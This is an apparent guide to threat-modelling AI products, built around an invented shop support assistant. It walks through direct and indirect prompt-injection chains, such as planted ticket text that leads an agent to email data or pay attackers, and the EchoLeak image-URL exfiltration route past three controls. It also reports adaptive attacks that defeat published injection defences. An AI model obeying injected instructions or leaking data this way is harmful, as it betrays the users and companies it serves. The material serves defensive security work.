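# Writing a threat model for an AI product: prompt injection, supply chain poisoning, tool-use abuse and extraction

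## What a threat model is and what the four attack classes cover

A threat model is a written account of what a product protects, who might attack it, which attacks apply to it, what its makers do about each one and what risk remains afterwards. Threat modelling is the work of writing this account and keeping it current. Software companies have long done this for operating systems, databases and websites. The provider of an AI product (the organisation that develops it and offers it under its own name) can use the same method, with some changes because of how language models handle text. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers and operators of AI systems to analyse threats and manage the risks. Under the standard, their threat modelling should also cover attacks specific to AI.

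### The four questions

The security consultant Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The wording took from 2006 to 2014 to settle, and much of it is meant to prevent specific mistakes. "Working on" replaces "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen decisions about finished parts. The answer to that question can be a whiteboard sketch or a data flow diagram, a drawing of the product's components and the data that passes between them. "What can go wrong?" avoids the word "threat", whose meaning specialists argue about, so that an executive and an engineer can both answer.

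"What are we going to do about it?" is broader than "How do we fix it?", since a team can also remove the risky feature, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. In Shostack's example, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents. If nobody uses the pictures again, it may make sense to stop collecting them. "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats and fixed the problems. It now also covers whether the work was worth the time it took.

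Shostack argues, from experience rather than measurements, that teams should ask these questions early because later changes take more work. When a team changes an interface or a file format after release, any other software that relies on it may have to change too.

### Where the practice came from

Attempts to give the search for attacks some structure go back at least to Ed Amoroso's 1994 textbook, which Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* credits with early work on attack trees: diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that could achieve it. Microsoft's documented method dates from 1999, when two of its engineers, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked every product team to check its design against six kinds of threat. The initials spell STRIDE:

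- Spoofing: acting under someone else's identity.
- Tampering: changing data without authority.
- Repudiability: doing something forbidden in a way that nobody can trace or prove.
- Information disclosure: exposing information to people who should not see it.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable or unusable.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining more rights than one should have.

Security papers of that period mostly presented experts' conclusions about a system. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* calls the Microsoft paper revolutionary because it was the first to structure the process of finding threats, so that other people could do it themselves.

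By 2008 Microsoft had a four-step process of diagramming, listing threats, mitigating them and verifying the result, and the later four questions follow much the same order. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes how engineers drew the product, marked its trust boundaries and then checked each element of the diagram for the STRIDE threats that tend to affect that type of element. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees, such as where a customer's message enters a company's server. One reviewer wanted evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, but Shostack claimed only that they were useful.

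### Asset, threat, vulnerability, risk and control

Suppose an online shop shows each order on a page whose web address ends in the order number, and the shop's software doesn't check who is viewing the page. The customers' home addresses on these pages are an asset, something of value that the shop has to protect. The threat is that a stranger reads them. The missing check is the vulnerability, the weakness that makes the threat possible. Someone who types in other people's order numbers is carrying out an attack. A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the risk, such as a rule in the software that shows an order only to the customer who placed it.

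Risk is the term that people most often confuse with threat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens. The threat to the shop's addresses is therefore the same whether the shop has ten customers or ten million, but the risk is very different. Some risk remains with the control in place, because a thief with a customer's password can still open that customer's orders. This is called residual risk, and a named person has to accept it.

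Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect, "malicious or otherwise", so the term includes accidents. Some security specialists instead use "threat" for the person attacking, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* points out. A threat model is easier to follow if it calls that person the attacker.

### Why a language model complicates the method

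The model in this kind of AI product is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces its output by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider adds to the model's input to set its tone, rules and task. Retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches stored documents relevant to a question and adds them to that input, so the model can answer from material that was never in its training data. A tool is a function outside the model, such as an order lookup or a refund, that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it.

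An agent is a system in which the model's output triggers actions without a person approving each one. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an openly edited security guide, describes a range of such systems, from a camera that opens a door to software that plans and acts in a loop with no human involvement.

The model receives the system prompt, the user's question, retrieved passages and tool results as one stream of text, though the user sees only the question they typed. Nothing in the stream reliably separates the provider's instructions from material the model is only supposed to process.

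In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the input apart from the command so that the database never interprets it as one. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts the next token, the small unit of text it works in. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

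David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its privileges. Developers can make an attack harder by training models to give real instructions priority or by marking outside text as data, but neither method creates the missing boundary between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

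This changes how a provider answers three of the four questions. The team has to ask "What can go wrong?" of every source of text that reaches the model, including sources that look like passive reference material. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating any boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. The answer to "What are we going to do about it?" will seldom be that the team has eliminated the vulnerability. More often, the team limits what a misled model can do and records the remaining risk. "Did we do a good job?" is also harder to answer, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single passed test is weak evidence.

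### The four attack classes

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a way in and that similar controls can meet. Four of them cover most of what is new about securing a product built on a language model:

- Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it, and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email.
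- Supply chain poisoning is the corruption of data, models, packages or tools before or as they enter the product.
- Tool-use abuse is harmful use of actions the model is permitted to take, whether or not an attacker prompted it.
- Extraction is the recovery of training data, hidden prompts, stored documents or the model itself, mainly through queries.

Ordinary software threats, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, still apply to an AI product. Providers can handle them with existing methods.

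The attack classes overlap, which causes trouble when someone has to write the entries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, sorts attacks on generative AI largely by the attacker's goal, so prompt injection appears under four headings: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. That is harmless in a reference work, but in a threat model it would mean four entries for one planted email, with four ratings that could become inconsistent and no obvious person in charge.

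A provider can avoid this by filing each chain of events under the class that describes how the attacker gets in, with a cross-reference to the class that describes the effect. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly treats the hijacking of an agent's goals as an impact, and prompt injection and related paths as ways to cause it.

Most of the remaining doubtful cases can be settled by checking what the attacker planted or corrupted. Planted instructions count as injection, while corrupted facts, model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), code or tool packages count as poisoning. For example, if an attacker can edit a company wiki page used for retrieval, adding an instruction to send the model's answers to an outside address is injection, and adding a false refund policy for the model to repeat as fact is poisoning. If the attacker adds both, the page needs two entries.

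### One chain, from an email to a payment

Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming mail and can pay invoices through a payment tool. An outsider sends a message that looks like a routine supplier query but further down contains instructions for the model to pay a certain sum into a certain account. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the message enters the model's input alongside the employee's request. The model's output then calls the payment tool, which pays because the assistant has permission to make payments.

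The attacker got in through an instruction hidden in content, so the provider files the chain under indirect prompt injection. The attack then used a permitted action to cause harm, so the entry cross-references tool-use abuse. Without that reference, the engineer responsible for the payment tool could read everything filed under tool-use abuse and never learn of the attack.

The cross-reference also leads to more dependable controls than a filter on incoming mail, which will miss some planted instructions. David C passes on the simpler principle that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. A company wouldn't let a stranger who emails it use its payment tool, so a model reading strangers' email should not have that tool either.

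Small changes to the story move it to a different class:

| What happens | File under | Cross-refer to |
|---|---|---|
| An email contains instructions, and the assistant pays the sender | Prompt injection | Tool-use abuse |
| An email contains instructions, and the assistant sends back confidential contracts | Prompt injection | Extraction |
| An outsider slips false bank details into the supplier records, and the assistant pays the wrong account | Supply chain poisoning | Tool-use abuse |
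| An employee's vague request leads the assistant to pay an invoice twice | Tool-use abuse | None |
| A user questions the assistant until its answers reveal the system prompt | Extraction | None |

The double payment involves no attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes tool misuse, one of the risks on OWASP's list for agents, to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs. Under the filing rule, misuse that starts with a poisoned input belongs to injection or poisoning, and the rest stays with tool-use abuse.

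Classing the last row as extraction is a judgement call. A user who types commands to get the system prompt is also, in a sense, injecting a prompt, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss information extraction as part of direct prompting. But the attack ends when the answer appears on the screen, so there is no chain to trace, and the useful controls are the ones for extraction.

### What the finished document contains

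A complete threat model has six parts. The first is a system description, which answers the question "What are we working on?" by listing the components, the data that flows between them, the trust boundaries and the assets. In this report's worked example, an invented support assistant, every later decision starts from that description. The second part lists the assumptions that the provider accepts without checking them in this document, such as that the company hosting the model keeps intruders off its servers. If an assumption turns out to be false, the team can use this list to find which entries to reopen.

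The team fills in the applicability table with help from published catalogues of attacks, marking each attack class as applicable or excluded and giving the reason. Kohnfelder and Garg accepted in 1999 that product teams could often reasonably leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed, but they still wanted every such case identified and justified. If an entry is blank, an auditor can't tell whether the team ruled the attack out or never thought of it.

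One entry per threat follows the table, covering the asset at stake, the attacker, the way in, the effect with its cross-reference, the rating, the controls and the tests that check them. A separate list gives the residual risks, each with the name of the person who accepted it. This list may be long even when the engineering is careful. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after the provider has applied controls.

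The document ends with a version history, which records what changed in the product, when it changed, and which entries the team reviewed as a result. NIST describes the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time", and for AI products that time can be short. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that a new model, a reworded system prompt, an extra document source or an added tool can each invalidate earlier test results. The history therefore has to cover changes to prompts and settings as well as code.

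## Describing the product: components, data flows and owners

A team can't list the attacks on a product until it has agreed what the product contains. If the description omits that an assistant can send email, the team probably won't consider who might make it send one. Microsoft advises teams to describe the system as it operates, because design documents tend to show a simplified version. Many teams find that AI systems fail more between components, where people have assumed a control without enforcing it, than at their obvious boundaries.

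The description takes four steps, which mostly follow a first pass that the OWASP AI Exchange recommends:

1. Draw how data, instructions and actions move through the product.
2. List the model, prompts, data stores, tools and infrastructure at each step.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. Give each part an owner or supplier.

### The support assistant

The worked example is an invented online shop with an AI assistant on its website. The shop is the provider.

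- Users: Customers sign in and type into a chat window.
- Model: The shop calls a third party's language model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's.
- Retrieval: The assistant searches public help pages, internal runbooks (step-by-step instructions for support staff) and customer tickets. Anyone can create a ticket by emailing the support address.
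- Tools: The model's output can trigger an order lookup, a refund of up to 200 dollars or an email. No employee approves these actions, so the assistant is an agent.
- Replies: The customer's browser displays replies as Markdown, a simple formatting notation that also allows links and images.
- Memory: The assistant carries nothing over from one session to the next.

Someone who examined the running system would also find several weaknesses. The search covers every customer's tickets, because an old ticket often contains the fix for a new problem. The order and refund tools use a single service account that can reach all orders. The 200-dollar limit applies to each refund separately, and the email tool accepts any address. The assistant has no memory, but new tickets enter the search index every night, so one customer's words can still appear in another customer's session.

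Microsoft recommends identifying assets, including abstract ones such as users' trust, before looking for attacks. The shop has to protect the personal details in orders and tickets, the money it could lose through refunds, its internal runbooks and its reputation as a sender of email. The accuracy of the assistant's advice is an asset too. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites a Canadian case in which a court made an airline pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its bereavement policy.

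Microsoft also wants teams to decide which actions the system should never take. The shop decides that the assistant must never send one customer's details to anyone else.

### Drawing the flow

The usual drawing of a product is a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* uses a circle for a process (a running program), two parallel lines for a data store, a rectangle for a person or outside system, and a one-way arrow for data in motion. Dotted lines show trust boundaries. Shostack + Associates warn that people sometimes mistake this diagram for the whole threat model.

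A numbered list can hold the same information, and later entries can refer to its steps. This is the flow for one message to the support assistant:

1. The customer types a message, and the browser sends it to the shop's server.
2. The server converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning.
3. The search index returns the passages with the most similar embeddings, whether they come from help pages, runbooks or tickets.
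4. The server assembles the model's input from the system prompt, descriptions of the three tools, the conversation so far, the new message and the passages.
5. The server sends this input to the model supplier's API.
6. The supplier's API returns the model's output, which is either a reply or a tool call.
7. If the output is a tool call, the server runs the tool, adds the result to the input and goes back to step 5.
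8. If the output is a reply, the server sends it to the browser, which displays it and loads any images it links to.
9. When the session ends, the server discards the conversation but keeps a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls for 30 days.

The model can't reliably tell instructions from data, so the team should mark the customer's message, the passages and the tool results as possible instructions, even if they were meant only as data. Step 4 deserves the most detail. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary because assumptions about trust accumulate there unnoticed.

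The team then lists the parts that each step depends on. This turns up parts that a whiteboard sketch tends to omit, such as the program that computes embeddings in step 2, the password for the service account in step 7 and the log in step 9. The list is also useful later to penetration testers, the specialists a company hires to attack its own systems. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) recommends giving testers the standing prompts, the expected data formats and details of every system that feeds the model or uses its output.

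### Marking the trust boundaries

According to material from Tufts University, a call that crosses a boundary often needs authentication, to establish who is calling, and authorisation, to establish what the caller may do. The receiver may also have to treat the data as untrusted and either validate or block it.

Some of the shop's boundaries are easy to find. A customer's message crosses one in step 1, and in step 5 the shop sends its data to another company's computers. The tool calls in step 7 cross into the order, payment and email systems, and the reply in step 8 crosses into a browser that the shop doesn't control.

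The boundary in step 6 is easier to miss. The shop has a contract with the model's supplier and may trust the company completely, but anyone whose text was in the model's input can influence its output. nccdavid argues that designers should treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it access to anything they would not give an attacker. The shop doesn't meet that standard, because the model's output can reach every order through the service account.

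The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, Agentic Threat Modeling's procedure for systems that contain agents, includes a check that exposes the same problem. The team traces the user's identity through the design and notes where it disappears. In the support assistant, this happens in step 7, where the server has the signed-in customer's identity but the order system receives only the service account's. The order system therefore can't check whether that customer placed the order.

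### The five stages of retrieval

Steps 2 to 4 of the flow cover only part of retrieval because they leave out how documents get into the index. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), in many deployments the company knows all the sources in advance and few people can write to them. That holds for the shop's help pages and runbooks, but not for its tickets.

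The OWASP AI Exchange divides the pipeline into five stages, each with its own trust boundary. For the support assistant they look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Question at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | A nightly job collects help pages, runbooks and tickets | Who can write or change each source? |
| Indexing | The job splits the documents into passages, computes an embedding for each and stores both in the index | What else can write to the index? |
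| Retrieval | The server fetches the passages closest to the customer's message | Could this customer have opened the original document? |
| Augmentation | The server inserts the passages into the model's input | Does the input show where each passage came from? |
| Generation | The model produces a reply or a tool call | Where does the output go, and what checks it first? |

A ticket system normally shows a ticket only to the customer who wrote it and to support staff, but an index built from those tickets rarely enforces the same permissions on each document. The shop's index doesn't enforce them, so the description should state that any customer's question can retrieve a passage from any ticket, or from a runbook meant only for staff.

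Sources are hard to track at the augmentation stage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that retrieved text has uncertain origins and that systems can lose the record of a passage's origin during the search. It calls for research on preserving that record. The shop can store a source label with every passage, so that it can at least find out afterwards which ticket influenced an answer.

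The description should also cover what happens after a deletion and when something breaks, which a diagram of normal operation doesn't show. If support staff delete a ticket, its passages and embeddings may stay in the index unless the nightly job removes them too. If the search fails and the server lets the model answer from its training alone, customers get replies that no help page supports, and an attacker may be able to cause that failure on purpose.

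### Delivery models and owners

Whether the shop can fix a weakness itself depends on who runs the part that contains it. The OWASP AI Exchange describes three common ways to obtain a model:

- Hosted model: The supplier operates the model and its servers. The provider remains responsible for its own application, prompts, retrieved data, user identities, tool permissions, handling of outputs and monitoring.
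- Self-run external model: The provider runs a model that someone else made. It takes on everything in the hosted case, and also has to choose the model, verify that the files are genuine, isolate and patch the servers, and provide enough capacity.
- Trained or adapted model: The provider trains a model or changes an existing one. It is then also responsible for the training data, the training process, the evaluation and the decision to release. If it fine-tunes a hosted model (trains it further on its own examples), it shares these duties with the supplier.

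A product often combines hosted and self-run components, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording who is responsible for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. The support assistant, for example, uses a hosted language model and an open embedding model that the shop downloaded and runs itself. If the threat model called the whole product "hosted", the shop might not think to check the downloaded files.

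| Part | Who supplies or runs it | Owner at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Outside supplier | Platform lead |
| Embedding model | Outside developer supplies it, shop runs it | Platform lead |
| Search index and logs | Shop, on a cloud company's servers | Platform lead |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Shop | Assistant team lead |
| Help pages and runbooks | Shop | Support manager |
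| Tickets | Customers and outsiders write them, shop stores them | Support manager |
| Order lookup and refund tools | Shop | Payments lead |
| Email tool | Shop, through an outside email service | Assistant team lead |
| Chat window | Shop | Website lead |

Each row has one owner because CoSAI holds that every component should have exactly one accountable party. Without this division, it expects the companies involved to blame one another. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that gets past a customer chatbot's defences and exposes personal data from a connected database. The company that made the model is responsible for how susceptible the model is to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud company is responsible for keeping its tenants' systems separate. The application's developer should have built input checks and access controls to keep the chatbot away from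 the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could reach and prepared for incidents.

The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. CoSAI also has a table of who is responsible for each kind of text in a prompt, which lists responsibility for retrieved documents on a managed platform as "Shared". It assigns the prompts for tool calls to the company that supplies the agent software, but the shop wrote that software itself, so it can't copy the table as it stands. The shop selects and stores its own documents and writes its own tool descriptions, so it should take responsibility for both.

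Other schemes divide the work by role. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix distributes 247 control objectives among five supply chain roles, according to its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). The shop fits the application provider role. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) make such a company accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it offers.

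The platform lead owns the hosted model but can't inspect its servers, so they have to get answers from the supplier. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests asking where the model runs, since a "private instance" may be a private API in front of a shared model. The shop should also ask what the supplier logs, who or what monitors the logs, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on customers' inputs. A court order can override a promise about retention, as happened to OpenAI in the United States. Whatever the answers are, the supplier needs the input in readable form, because the model can't process it otherwise.

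CoSAI lists the evidence to request from suppliers. A model's supplier should provide documentation of the model and its training data, the results of bias evaluations and simulated attacks, and a list of its software components. A cloud company should provide an independent audit report, a summary of its penetration tests and its incident response commitments. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the shop can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier.

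### Stating who the attacker is

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A provider can describe the attackers it is worried about in the same terms, because "a hacker" is too vague to help anyone choose a control.

One taxonomy lists four goals for attacks on generative AI. An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system (availability breakdown), make it produce output that serves the attacker (integrity violation), obtain restricted information (privacy compromise) or get around the owner's limits on what the system may produce (misuse enablement).

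Capabilities describe the attacker's access. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the model, and one with resource control can change documents or web pages that the model reads while running. Training data control is the ability to alter the training examples, and model control is the ability to alter the model's parameters.

Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where they know little or nothing. Gray-box covers the cases in between. For the support assistant, the shop might start with these four people:

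| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who wants an undeserved refund | Query access, and resource control through tickets | Black-box | Integrity |
| Outsider who emails the support address | Resource control through tickets | Black-box | Privacy or integrity |
| Employee with a grudge who can edit runbooks | Resource control | Gray-box | Integrity or availability |
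| Intruder at the model's supplier | Model control | White-box for the model | Any of the four |

The shop has to work out access from the data flow, as the first row shows. A customer can email a ticket and influence what the model reads in other sessions, even though they seem to have only query access.

Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. In the knowledge column, the shop should assume that a persistent customer will eventually learn the system prompt and so become a gray-box attacker.

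It also helps to write down what the attacker can't do. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), which measures how models respond to corrupted passages, does this well. Its attacker can rewrite passages after retrieval and before the system assembles the prompt, but cannot retrain the model, alter the index or change which passages the search returns. Readers can see from these limits which attacks the results don't cover, such as planting new documents in an index.

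For the first attacker, the shop could write: "The attacker has an ordinary customer account and can chat with the assistant and create tickets, but cannot edit help pages or runbooks, write directly to the index or change the system prompt."

### Writing assumptions that someone can check

Each "cannot" in that statement is an assumption, and the shop could be wrong about any of them. Slides from CIF Seminars (2020) call wrong assumptions the main cause of security problems. They list wrong assumptions about data formats, the guarantees that other components provide, how trustworthy components are, what attackers can do and how users behave. One example is the belief that a later part of the process will handle access control. The shop would make this mistake if it expected the order system to check which customer was asking.

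Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, studied the use of assumptions in 96 threat models of an industrial online service. They note that in practice teams tend to leave their assumptions implicit. If a team excludes a real threat because of a false assumption and has no written record of it, reviewers can't trace the omission to that assumption.

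*CERIAS Tech Report 2018-2* (2018) describes a structured design method for exposing, documenting and checking assumptions, in which a person may have to do the checking. A provider can get most of the benefit by recording, for each assumption, the claim, the threats it excludes or makes less serious, who checks it, and how and when they do so. The claim has to be specific enough that a check could prove it wrong.

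| Too vague | Checkable | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier looks after our data | The supplier deletes our inputs within 30 days and does not train on them | The platform lead reads the contract and the account settings |
| The runbooks are trustworthy | Only team leaders in support can edit runbooks | The support manager exports the list of people with editing rights |
| The model won't give large refunds | The refund tool rejects any amount over 200 dollars, whatever the model's output | An automated test requests a refund of 201 dollars |
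| Customers can't see each other's data | The search returns only the signed-in customer's own tickets | A tester signs in as one customer and asks about another's ticket |

The last check would fail because the support assistant searches everyone's tickets. The shop would then have to strike out the assumption and reopen every threat it had excluded because of it. The vague version might have gone unchallenged for years, since the website's order pages do keep customers' data separate and anyone who looked there would have agreed with it.

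## Prompt injection: how it works and how to write the entry

Anyone who can put text into a model's input can influence its output. The injection entry for the support assistant therefore has to record who can add text, by what route, and what the output can trigger.

### Direct injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. Against the support assistant it could go like this:

1. A customer types a message that conflicts with the system prompt, perhaps by claiming to be a supervisor who has approved an exception to the refund rules.
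2. The server puts the message into the same input as the system prompt.
3. The model's output depends on everything in that input, and with the right wording a refund call becomes more likely than a refusal.
4. The server runs the refund tool, because nothing outside the model checks the customer's claim.

*Input threats*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, compares this to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into breaking a rule. Attackers may ask the model to play a role, disguise a request with unusual spelling or encoding, or split it into parts that look harmless. Some attacks take a whole conversation, so a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth. A filter that checks each message separately can miss the change.

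Any product that accepts free text from outsiders is exposed to direct injection. The damage often stays within the attacker's own session, though it can still embarrass the provider, as when a user got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to use offensive language in 2024. Other people can be harmed too if the model can access their data. The shop's order lookup can read every order, so a customer who gets the model to look up someone else's order number can see that person's address.

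In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this kind of attack jailbreaking. He coined the term "prompt injection" and reserves it for attacks that mix untrusted content with trusted instructions. The shop can keep both under one attack class, but each needs its own entry. The customer is the attacker in a direct injection and usually the victim in an indirect one, so the controls differ.

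### Indirect injection

In an indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives inside content that the product reads while serving someone else. The attacker never has to open the chat window:

1. An outsider emails the support address about a late delivery and includes instructions for the model.
2. The ticket system stores the email, and the nightly job adds its passages to the search index.
3. A week later, a customer asks the assistant about a late delivery. The search returns the planted passage because its topic is close to the question.
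4. The server inserts the passage into the model's input beside the customer's question.
5. The model's output follows the planted instructions, for example by calling the email tool or adding an image to the reply.
6. The server runs the tool or sends the reply.

The customer may see nothing wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which entrants had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the final reply.

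Tickets are one route among several. For each route, a particular product feature creates the exposure:

| Route | Feature that exposes the product | Does the support assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | The index includes text that outsiders can write or edit | Yes, tickets |
| Email | The product reads incoming messages | Yes, because emails become tickets |
| Web pages | The product can browse or search the web | No |
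| Images | The model accepts pictures, scans or screenshots | No, provided the nightly job ignores attachments |
| Tool results | A tool returns text that someone else entered | Yes, if orders include customers' delivery notes |
| Stored memory | The product saves text from one session for use in another | No memory, but the ticket index has a similar effect |

Two of the "no" answers depend on decisions that someone could reverse without thinking about security. For example, if the support manager asks for the assistant to read photographs of damaged goods, attackers could then inject prompts through images. OWASP describes a helpdesk case in which a user uploads a screenshot that shows an ordinary problem but also contains small, faint text addressed to the model. An attacker can also steer the model by adjusting an image's pixels, without any readable text, so a person inspecting the picture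 would find nothing.

Web pages give the attacker more control, because a browsing agent may see a whole page that the attacker designed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets the attacker change a pop-up and the appearance of attacker-controlled pages, but not the user's task, the agent's prompt or the defence. A provider with a browsing product could copy that statement almost word for word into its description of the attacker.

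OWASP calls the attack stored injection when the planted text sits in a data store and returns in later sessions, as in the shop's ticket attack. A memory feature makes cleanup harder because the model may have saved its own summary of the instructions, and deleting the original email would not remove that summary.

Attacks also tend to succeed considerably more often when the user's request is vague, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences. A request like "Deal with my return" leaves the model to work out the steps, and an attacker can supply one in a planted passage. The shop can't make customers write precisely, but it could offer buttons for common tasks.

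### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker who wants to steal data needs more than a model that follows the wrong instructions. Willison names three conditions that together permit the theft and calls them the "lethal trifecta". The support assistant meets all of them:

- Attacker-influenced content: the model reads customers' messages and tickets that anyone can create.
- Access to sensitive data: the model's input can include other customers' tickets and internal runbooks, and the order lookup can reach every order.
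- A way to send data out: the email tool accepts any address, and the customer's browser loads images from any website.

If one condition is missing, this kind of theft fails, but other harms remain possible. An attacker can still trigger a refund when the system has no way to send data out, or plant a false answer when it has no access to sensitive data. In a direct injection, the third condition, a way to send data out, is always present because the attacker can read the reply in the chat window.

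The team has to check for all three conditions across the whole product, because an addition that looks harmless can supply whichever conditions are missing. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store code, that met all three by itself. It let agents read public problem reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

Willison also lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, which is often the easiest condition to remove. Few of the shop's customers would miss images from unknown websites, but an assistant that can't read tickets or orders is not much use to them.

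### EchoLeak: a way out without an email tool

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. It couldn't send email on its own when researchers at Aim Security examined it in January 2025, but they found that a single incoming email could make it leak internal data. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack:

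1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like a normal business request.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter. Retrieval brings the email into the model's input together with confidential material.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model's output includes an image. The image's web address leads to the attacker's server and contains the confidential details.
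4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically and so sends the address, with the data in it, to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had three controls that should have interrupted this chain, and the attack got past each one. The shop can use the failures as a checklist:

| Microsoft's control | Why it failed | What the shop should check |
|---|---|---|
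| A classifier that looked for injections in incoming content | The email read like a request to a person | Does any other control depend on the ticket filter catching everything? |
| A filter that removed outside links from replies | It missed a less common way of writing a link | Does the server handle every form of link that the browser can display? |
| A browser policy that loaded images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request | Can any approved site fetch or redirect to another address? |

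Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, published the vulnerability in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high).

Step 8 of the support assistant's flow, where the browser displays the reply, has the same weakness. If the shop removed only its email tool, an attacker could still get data out.

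Browser controls don't cover every way data can leave either. In ShadowLeak, a related demonstration, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find sensitive data in a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. A provider whose agent can open web pages therefore needs to restrict the addresses its servers contact.

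### Filters, markers and trained resistance

Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside content from trusted content in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, for example, wrapping external text in tags and instructing the model to treat anything inside as non-authoritative. Their claim looks optimistic given tests of similar defences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who revise each attempt after seeing how the system responds. Some were programs that searched for better wording or learned by trial and error. Others were people, including more than 500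 who entered an online contest.

These are the results for the main injection defences under automated adaptive attack:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
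| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had achieved success rates as low as 1% against the first two and a rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

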